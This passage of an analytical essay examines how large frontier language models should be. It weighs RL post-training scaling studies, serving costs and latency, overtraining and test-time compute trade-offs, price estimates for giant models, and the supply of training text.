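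That is the best single result in favor of size, but it leaves out the compute used for pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cutting that RL compute to a sixth would save the equivalent of about 3 percent of the pretraining compute, too little to train a noticeably larger base model. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, the same cut would free enough to pretrain a base model with about 80 percent more compute. A compute-optimal model trained with that much more compute would have only about 35 percent more parameters, whereas Scout has more than twice as many active parameters as the dense model. Savings on RL alone would therefore not justify a model like Scout. The better argument for it is its higher performance ceiling, which the smaller model may never reach with any amount of RL.

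In the same study, doing the arithmetic in the final layer more precisely also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's estimated ceiling, from 52 to 61 percent, without making the model larger.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range of sizes. They ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 math problems. The share of test problems that a model failed, L, followed

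log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The coefficient k measures how quickly failures fall as RL compute grows. It rises with model size N up to a limit, K_max, and is half of that limit at N = N₀. In a model many times larger than N₀, further growth hardly changes k. In the experiments, the improvement from larger models was already tapering off beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model because it could take more training steps.

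Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 models. But Llama's 70-billion-parameter model peaked at about 50 percent on the held-out problems, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model reached about 59 percent, presumably because their earlier training differed.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, fixed the RL compute budget for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and tracked how much went to attempts, updates and grading. The larger the model, the fewer attempts and updates the budget allowed. The best split for the 3-billion-parameter model depended on the grader. With simple rules, the best runs put about 72 percent of compute into updates, compared with about 44 percent when a second model with 7 billion parameters graded the reasoning. But the best scores on two math tests ranged only from 69.8 to 71.4 percent across the five grading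 methods. The tests had 500 questions in total, so differences that small could easily be chance.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

These three studies started from finished base models, so they did not count the extra compute used to pretrain the larger ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, counted the compute for both pretraining and RL. To keep the total manageable, they used chess, pretraining models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out candidate lines of play before moving, and trained them with RL on chess puzzles.

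Their results fit a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the success rate after RL, L is now the pretraining loss, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of it. The first term is the success rate at that reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

A lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after the same amount of RL, and at the largest RL budgets the ranking of models by loss matched their ranking by score almost perfectly. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL also rises with pretraining, but it depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of parameters. A lab planning heavy RL therefore has a reason to improve its base model, though some of that improvement should come from more data.

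Shen and colleagues use this law to calculate that the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for one with 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stays close to Hoffmann's rule. Raising RL's share from 20 to 28 percent leaves a tenth less compute for pretraining, which makes the compute-optimal model only about 5 percent smaller, and models would still grow with the total budget.

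The trend toward RL may not continue indefinitely. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates the best way to divide compute among pretraining, imitation of worked examples and RL for a simplified learner. Pretraining takes the largest share, while RL's share rises at first and then falls as the total budget grows. If the combined budget for the two later stages is fixed, RL should get more of it when the pretrained model is better.

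Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, provide some evidence that larger models do not gain more from RL. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied RL until the scores stopped improving. On competition math, the larger model scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than using the larger model did.

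The extra text added only about 20 percent to the smaller model's pretraining compute, while the larger model needed four times as much compute as the smaller one. But the comparison put the larger model at a disadvantage. It was trained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla ratio of 20, while the smaller model was trained on 50. The added text also closely matched the test, and a general-purpose model can't specialize like this for every task.

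### Whether RL can go beyond the base model

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and labs have to improve the base model to raise that limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this was true of the RL methods then in use. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

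RL-trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain such results. Yue and colleagues found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems that a base model sometimes solved.

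Others disagreed. The ProRL project gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16,000 GPU-hours of RL. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivaled larger models on some tests. Shen and colleagues also report that Yuan's group found that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones, and that Sun's group saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

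Bansal and colleagues blame the usual order of training. When their models first imitated worked solutions, later RL improved pass@1 but reduced pass@32. RL applied directly to the base model improved both. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because the math tests by Yue and colleagues also included models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Training order may still be part of the explanation if those base models had already seen many worked solutions in pretraining. The two studies also measured up to different numbers of attempts, and some of the crossovers that Yue's group found came only after more than 32.

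In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could see the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Whether making an unlikely correct move more likely counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A move with a 1 percent chance will usually turn up within a few hundred attempts, so by the pass@k measure the model could already find it, but a user who wants one good answer would almost never get it.

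For model size, the definition of a new skill matters less than whether the base model succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce anything. Even if RL can combine old skills into new ones, a model that never gets a reward can't learn from this kind of training. Better base models succeed more often, though Bansal's results suggest that suitable data can sometimes raise the success rate more efficiently than adding parameters.

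### How slowly RL gains grow

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of the returns to RL at frontier scale, starting from OpenAI's charts for o1. In those charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on a math competition from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord therefore estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart supports this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute took OpenAI's models from about 26 to 88 percent.

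Ord then compared RL with pretraining. By earlier estimates, a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly one GPT generation, improved performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because labs were using so little compute for it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that RL had reached the same scale as pretraining, and from that point another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast in 2025 that RL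 would soon reach the limit of available training compute, perhaps within a year, and then grow only about fourfold a year.

*How well does RL scale* (2025), an online discussion of the essay, contains two main objections. One commenter pointed out that extra test-time compute eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the point at which this happens. The commenter argued that no amount of extra reasoning would make a weak older model match a newer one, so an exchange rate between RL compute and test-time compute understates what RL adds. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that most of RL's benefit comes from this longer reasoning, which customers still have to pay for.

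Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, thought Ord's slope was too pessimistic. Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain. Jacob guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, which would reduce the millionfold increase to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. Part of the slowdown may come from longer responses. During DeepSeek-R1's training, the average response grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Labs could avoid some of this slowdown by limiting the length of responses.

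To see what these slopes would mean for model size, suppose capability rises by a · log P + b · log R, where P is pretraining compute and R is now RL compute. For a fixed total, capability is highest when P/R = a/b. Ord's figures make a/b 3, so RL should get 25 percent of the compute, while Jacob's imply 33 to 40 percent. The compute-optimal model would then be 13 percent smaller with Ord's slope, and up to 23 percent smaller with Jacob's, than if all the compute went to pretraining. So even quite different views of RL's returns lead to similar model sizes, provided that the gains are logarithmic and add up.

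The gains from pretraining and RL may not simply add up, because RL can teach skills that ordinary text doesn't. A third commenter on *How well does RL scale* suggested that even if 5 percent of the training budget were the best share for abilities both methods can teach, labs might still give RL 70 percent because of the skills only it can teach. The compute-optimal base model would then be about 45 percent smaller than if pretraining got the whole budget.

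### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's choices in 2025 make more sense given how little labs had been spending on RL. To continue the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but that estimate covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more when experiments are included.

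Until about September 2024, most labs used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For example, a developer spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training could match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Epoch warns that this tenfold saving on pretraining is rough and varies by benchmark.

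Nesov estimated that in 2025 an additional unit of compute helped about 30 times as much in post-training as in pretraining. He gave no derivation, but the simple model gives a similar figure. An extra unit of compute adds b/R if spent on RL and a/P if spent on pretraining, so RL's advantage is (b/a) × (P/R). With Ord's slopes and 100 times as much compute spent on pretraining as on RL, the advantage is about 33. If the two slopes were equal, as Epoch's comparison suggests, it would be 100. Epoch's comparison probably includes the benefit of longer reasoning, which Ord counts separately.

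Both advantages shrink quickly as RL compute grows. Once RL reaches a tenth of pretraining, it is only 3 to 10 times as effective per unit of compute. With Ord's slopes, the advantage disappears when RL reaches a third of pretraining. Nesov's figure therefore fits the start of the RL boom better than its later stages, and he expected the balance to move back toward pretraining.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks to do that well. Every experiment on a larger model takes longer and costs more, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Nesov adds that the shortage of new racks, which limited what OpenAI could serve, also kept it from generating attempts efficiently with such a big model.

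Most of these obstacles were temporary, and OpenAI has since had time to collect tasks and install new racks. Slow experimentation is a more lasting obstacle, because researchers will always be able to try more ideas in a month with a smaller model. That may be a better reason to expect mid-sized models than any of the measured RL curves, but it matters less once a lab has settled on a method and mainly wants to apply it at full scale.

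### How far the small studies carry over

The most consistent finding is that a better base model gives a better model after RL. This holds in chess, in math, and across several model families. It probably holds at the frontier too, where Fable 5.2 narrowly outscored Opus 5.5, which has a smaller base.

The numbers are much less likely to transfer. Shen and colleagues extrapolated their shares only to 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's 10²⁶ threshold. Tan and colleagues tested only dense models, and the tapering they found beyond 32 billion parameters is based on very few sizes. The tapering could also be due to their problem set, since a model has less to gain once the remaining problems are either easy or nearly impossible for it. No frontier lab has published a comparison of the same RL recipe across several model sizes that includes pretraining costs.

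Frontier RL also covers far more than math. Tan and colleagues found that RL on math barely improved code or science scores and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles, so a lab that wants a general model has to train on many kinds of task, some much longer than a math problem. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 200-step task without a mistake about 13 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will do so less than 2 percent of the time. So on long tasks a slightly better base model can get a useful reward several times as often, which would favor size more than the math studies suggest. Labs can reduce that advantage by rewarding partial progress or starting a smaller model on shorter tasks.

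## What it costs to serve a larger model

The main argument for keeping commercial models mid-sized is that larger ones cost more to serve. How much more depends on which parts of the model grow, how many customers use it at once, and how quickly they want answers.

### The cost of one token

To generate a token, the chips do about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each active parameter, read the model's parameters from memory, and read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

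Companies handle many customers' requests together, in a batch, and each pass through the model gives every customer in the batch one new token. With B customers, a pass takes at least as long as the slower of

arithmetic time = 2 × B × N_active / F

memory time = (W + B × S) / M

F is the FLOP the chips can do per second, and M is the bytes they can read per second. W is the size of the model's parameters in bytes, and S is the size of one customer's stored context. A pass takes as long as the slower of the two times, because chips can calculate while they read. Dividing that time by B gives the chip time per token, which determines the cost.

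W includes nearly all of a mixture-of-experts model, because different customers' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses 1/s of the experts, a batch of B tokens uses an average of 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B of them, according to *Inference economics of language models*. With s = 8, a batch of 32 tokens uses almost 99 percent of the experts.

Suppose a dense model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour. Reading the 70 gigabytes of parameters at 3.3 terabytes per second takes 21 milliseconds, so a single customer gets 47 tokens per second, at a cost of about $12 per million. With 300 customers served at once, the arithmetic also takes 21 milliseconds, so each token takes no longer and the cost falls to about 4 cents per million. With more than 300, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. Real costs are several times higher,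 because this example leaves out stored contexts and delays between chips and assumes that the chip runs at its advertised speed.

In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Pope extends this to sparse models. Arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters when the batch size is about 300 times the sparsity ratio, whatever the size of the model. That is 2,400 customers at 8:1 and 9,000 at 30:1. Pope suggests doubling or tripling these numbers in practice. A leading company has enough customers to fill such batches, so extra total parameters add little to its cost per token. A company with few customers pays much more per token for the same model.

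Batching doesn't spread the cost of reading stored context, because each customer's context is different. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes for each token. Once a conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 gigabytes of context to produce each new token. On H100s at $2 an hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many total parameters but stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading a context of the same length costs about a sixth as much.

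Stored context matters more now that customers run agents for long sessions. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' memory, so companies have to move some stored context to slower memory. This narrows the cost gap between large and mid-sized models. Nesov estimates that stored context per token grows no faster than the square root of active parameters, so quadrupling the active parameters would at most double it.

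### Why larger models are slower

Spreading a model across more chips divides up the reading, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer. Past a certain number of chips, the extra delay outweighs the faster reading. According to *Inference economics of language models*, the shortest possible time per token for a large dense model is roughly proportional to

(number of layers)^(2/3) × N^(1/3)

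The number of layers tends to grow with N^(1/4), so the time grows with N^(1/6) × N^(1/3), which is √N. Quadrupling the size of a dense model therefore halves its top speed. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generates 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion one. These speeds are close to what leading providers achieved in 2024.

The table gives the same study's estimates for serving four models efficiently on H100s at $2 an hour. The estimates assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The GPT-4 estimate uses sixteen-bit parameters and the others use eight-bit, which makes GPT-4 look somewhat more expensive.

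| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second per customer | Cost per million tokens | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion, dense | 107 | $0.27 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active, 671 billion total | 116 | $1.10 | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion, dense | 61 | $1.31 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion total (rumored) | 61 | $4.53 | 213 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much to serve at a similar speed. This is probably partly because the batch is too small. A model with 18 times as many total parameters as active ones needs a batch of about 5,400 customers by Pope's rule, and this estimate uses 247. Nesov's argument that total parameters are cheap therefore holds only for companies that run large batches, which make it harder to answer quickly.

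Speculative decoding speeds up larger models more. In the study's estimates, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per token by about 12 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second.

Newer hardware has also made large models easier to serve. An H100 server has eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and each chip exchanges data about nine times faster with chips in the same server than with chips in other servers. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. If half the memory is reserved for stored contexts, the model needs 16 of these servers, and data for each token has to cross the slower links between them. Nvidia's GB200 rack connects 72 chips through fast links and has about 14 terabytes of memory, so the same model fits in one rack.

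### Adding training and serving costs

A developer that expects many customers should minimize the combined cost of training and serving. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculate the lifetime compute of a model that trains on D tokens and processes T tokens for customers as

6ND + 2NT

Serving a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so serving uses more compute than training once a model has served more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Overtraining a smaller model reduces total compute once the compute saved in serving exceeds the extra compute used in training.

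Working out the savings requires the constants in the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the published ones are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, although the team had used 20. The corrected one agrees with 20:

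L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075. Halving the parameters raises the second term to 0.104. To keep the loss the same, the third has to fall to 0.053, which requires training on about 3.65 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model therefore takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 percent more than the original 5.9 × 10²³. But the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for each token served, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Pope calculates that one rack running batches of 2,000 can produce about 128,000 tokens per second. At that rate, it would serve 2.5 trillion tokens in less than eight months.

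The table applies the corrected formula to models of several sizes with the same loss. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after serving 10 trillion tokens | Total after serving 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 | 16.2 | 106 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 14.7 | 78 |
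| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 11.7 | 16.7 | 62 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 23.5 | 59 |

Of these sizes, a model with 35 billion parameters is best for serving 10 trillion tokens, and one with 20 billion parameters is best for serving 100 trillion tokens. Shrinking the model further soon becomes impractical, because by this formula no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss, however much data it trained on.

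The last two rows may be optimistic because they extrapolate to far more tokens per parameter than most of the original runs used. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the ratio rose, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predict.

Smaller models save more money than one would expect from these FLOP counts. When a model writes one token at a time, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so each FLOP costs more than it does in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training but only 1 percent when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of demand, they calculated that a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model would use only 1.3 percent more compute than the model that minimized compute,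 but would cost 36 percent more than the one that minimized cost.

An efficiency of one percent is very low for a company that serves requests in large batches. According to *Inference economics of language models*, chips are three to five times less efficient at generating output than at processing input. If chips were a quarter as efficient at generating output as they are in training, the 35-billion-parameter model would make up its extra cost after about 600 billion output tokens instead of 2.5 trillion.

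For a sparse model, N counts only the active parameters, so this calculation limits total parameters much less. Overtraining also requires more data (2.6 times as much in the 35-billion example), which a frontier lab may not have.

### Model size and test-time compute

A customer with a fixed budget can buy one answer from a large model or several from a smaller one. Suppose the smaller model costs a tenth as much. If it solves a problem 20 percent of the time, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing a correct answer, which beats a larger model that succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it solves a problem only 0.1 percent of the time, ten attempts have a 1 percent chance, and a larger model with a 5 percent success rate is the better purchase. Extra attempts help only if the customer can recognize the right answer.

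This trade-off drew wide attention before reasoning models were common. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition math problems. They trained one version to revise its answers and another to score each step of a solution, so a search could follow the most promising steps. Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty worked as well as sampling many answers and picking the best, and used about a quarter of the compute.

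The researchers then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times as large at equal total compute. Suppose both models train on X tokens and the larger one, with M times as many parameters, will generate Y tokens for customers. The budgets match if the smaller model generates

M + 3(M − 1) × X/Y

times as many tokens. With M = 14, that is 53 times as many if Y equals X, but only 18 times as many if Y is ten times X. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, extra test-time compute barely helped and the larger model was better. Heavy use favors the larger model on hard problems because the smaller one gets less extra compute per question.

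Later experiments found even larger effects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 math problems. The best method depended heavily on the model, the scoring system and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods across eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and also found that no single method was always best. But with the best method for each type of model, performance kept improving as the compute budget grew.

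All of these studies started with finished models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what size a developer should train if it already knows that customers will sample many answers. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L now measures failure on a task when the model gets k attempts. Training compute is still 6ND, and the test-time budget is 2Nk for each token position, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts the same budget allows. The team fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on far more data than under Chinchilla's rule.

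Roberts and colleagues tested this by training new, heavily overtrained models. With equal training and test-time budgets, the best of them beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On simple reasoning questions, a 37-million-parameter model solved 58 percent, compared with 18 percent for a 901-million-parameter model. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and got 27 attempts at each question, while the larger model got one attempt. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the best degree of overtraining was somewhat lower.

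These results probably overstate the case for small frontier models. Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that the correct answer can be picked out of 27 attempts without extra work. That is realistic for code with reliable tests but not for legal advice or a research plan. The tasks were also simple enough for tiny models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. For hard problems that the smaller model almost never solves, the finding by Snell and colleagues is more relevant, and those may be the problems for which customers most want a frontier model.

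### Two prices for a giant model

In 2024, Erdil calculated a price for serving a model with 100 trillion parameters that is 18 times higher than the price Nesov calculated in 2026 for a larger one, with 240 trillion. Serving costs would limit model size much more severely at Erdil's price than at Nesov's.

| | Erdil, 2024 | Nesov, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 trillion | 240 trillion |
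| Active parameters | 12.5 trillion if the ratio is 8:1 | 7.9 trillion |
| Hardware | Available in 2024, such as the H200 | Nvidia Rubin racks, for a 2028 model |
| Arithmetic time on one processor die, per million tokens | 3.5 hours in eight-bit arithmetic | 15 minutes in four-bit arithmetic |
| Cost or price per million output tokens | $3,000 | $165 |
| Gross margin | None stated | Possibly above 70 percent |

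The arithmetic times assume that the chips run at full speed. Nesov's model needs about a fourteenth as much chip time because it has fewer active parameters, by a factor of 1.6, and each Rubin die does almost nine times as much arithmetic per second at the lower precision. But a Rubin die will cost more to run, so the saving in dollars is smaller.

But arithmetic accounts for only a small part of Erdil's figure. At $3 an hour, the rate he assumed for an H200 when estimating GPT-4's serving cost, 3.5 hours of arithmetic would cost about $10. The rest presumably comes from reading a huge model from memory and passing data between many small servers. Scaling up the GPT-4 estimate in the earlier table by a factor of 50 gives about $340 per million tokens at the same chip price. By the square-root rule, the scaled-up model would run at about 9 tokens per second. Erdil's model was somewhat faster,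 at 10 to 20 tokens per second, which requires smaller, less efficient batches.

Nesov instead started from the $10 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5, which he assumed has 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model would have six times as many. He expected a Rubin die to do 3.5 times as much arithmetic as a GB200 die for about 1.9 times the cost, cutting the cost per FLOP by a factor of 1.8. The input price would therefore rise by a factor of about 3.3, to $33 per million tokens. At five times the input price, output would cost $165 per million tokens.

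This method assumes that future racks will run the 2028 model as efficiently as current ones run Mythos 5. If they do, most of the memory and communication overhead behind Erdil's figure disappears. Nesov's estimate also depends on the size of Mythos 5. The newer figures he considers after Anthropic's disclosure imply about 910 billion active parameters for Fable 5, which probably shares a base model with Mythos. Using that count for Mythos 5 and keeping the 2028 model unchanged raises the prices to about $47 and $236.

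The gap between the estimates may be wider than these figures suggest, because Erdil's $3,000 appears to be the cost of serving the model, while Nesov's $165 is a price that may include a gross margin above 70 percent. If that margin applied to output tokens, the cost would be below $50, about a sixtieth of Erdil's figure. Nesov also points out that a company could make its profit on input tokens, which are most of the traffic, and sell output at cost.

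At $165 per million tokens and 60 tokens per second, an hour of continuous output would cost about $36, plus input. That is far less than the $110 to $220 an hour that led Erdil to compare such models to hiring a person. A smaller model could still be better value, but buyers would no longer have to weigh the larger one against the cost of hiring someone. Erdil's estimate seems reasonable for 2024 hardware and too pessimistic for 2028, while Nesov's is a best case that depends on racks nobody has yet used at this scale.

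### What customers pay in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI providers, lists the prices and typical speeds of several versions of the service on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column gives the price of an hour of continuous output, calculated from those prices and speeds.

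| Service | Input price per million | Output price per million | Tokens per second | One hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Flex | $5 | $25 | 48 | $4.32 |
| OpenAI standard | $10 | $50 | 35 | $6.30 |
| Microsoft Azure | $10 | $50 | 48 | $8.64 |
| OpenAI Fast | $20 | $100 | 65 | $23.40 |

The prices are consistent with how models are served. Input is cheaper than output because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips busier. OpenAI charges only $1 per million input tokens when it can reuse their stored context, since it doesn't have to repeat the arithmetic. Fast costs twice as much as standard service for 1.9 times the speed, or 1.4 times the speed on Azure. In the interview with Pope, Patel mentioned fast modes for coding tools that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributed this mainly to smaller batches.

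Astra's output price is a third of GPT-4.5's $150 and slightly below the $60 that OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4. If Astra has the rumored 10 trillion parameters, it is more than five times the rumored size of GPT-4, yet OpenAI sells it for less. Astra is slow compared with GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens per second in late 2024. OpenAI evidently thinks enough customers will accept a slower model if its answers are better.

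The cost of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than the price of the best model. Epoch AI puts the decline in that cost at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Part of the decline comes from smaller models reaching scores that once required larger ones, so these figures can't be used to forecast the price of a model of fixed size. But because of the decline, a large model has to stay well ahead of cheaper ones to justify its price.

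In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of compute can therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Companies can use this improvement to serve larger models or to serve more customers with their current models.

So far, demand has absorbed much of the new supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Customers were willing to pay for capable agents, but this growth came before Fable 5 went on general sale, so it is weak evidence of demand for the largest models. While chips are scarce, a model that takes three times as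 much chip time per token has to sell for about three times the price to earn its developer as much from the same chips. Anthropic charges only twice as much for Mythos 5 as for Opus 4.6.

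## Whether there is enough data for larger models

A compute-optimal model needs more training text as it grows, but the supply of text is growing far more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3 percent. Under Hoffmann's rule, a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year needs about twice as much text every year. This is why Sutskever called data a key constraint on scaling. But a shortage can also favor larger models, because the main options for a lab with spare compute and no new text are to repeat the text it has or to enlarge the model.

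### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a widely used estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated it to 2024. From the size of Google's index, they estimated that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages, each with around 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion. Including text that search engines can't reach, such as most social media posts, raises the total to about 3,100 trillion.

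Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that labs can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Applying that range to the median estimate leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, of which maybe half are text and the rest are images, video and other data. His 100 trillion tokens of text are a reasonable middle figure, but the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

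The amount of usable data also depends on how strictly it is filtered. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a research dataset of 280 trillion raw tokens from Common Crawl. A strict filter keeps 2.4 percent of them, or about 7 trillion. It is also unclear what counts as a duplicate at web scale, since two pages can match in meaning without sharing any wording, as Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*.

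Data was probably not yet the main limit on model size in 2026. Anthropic's stated limit for most of its 2026 models was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and Nesov's newer figure for Fable 5 was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Nesov's original ratio of tokens to parameters, an 8:1 model needs about 45 trillion training tokens at the lower figure and about 77 trillion at the higher one. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, among the largest amounts that any developer has disclosed.

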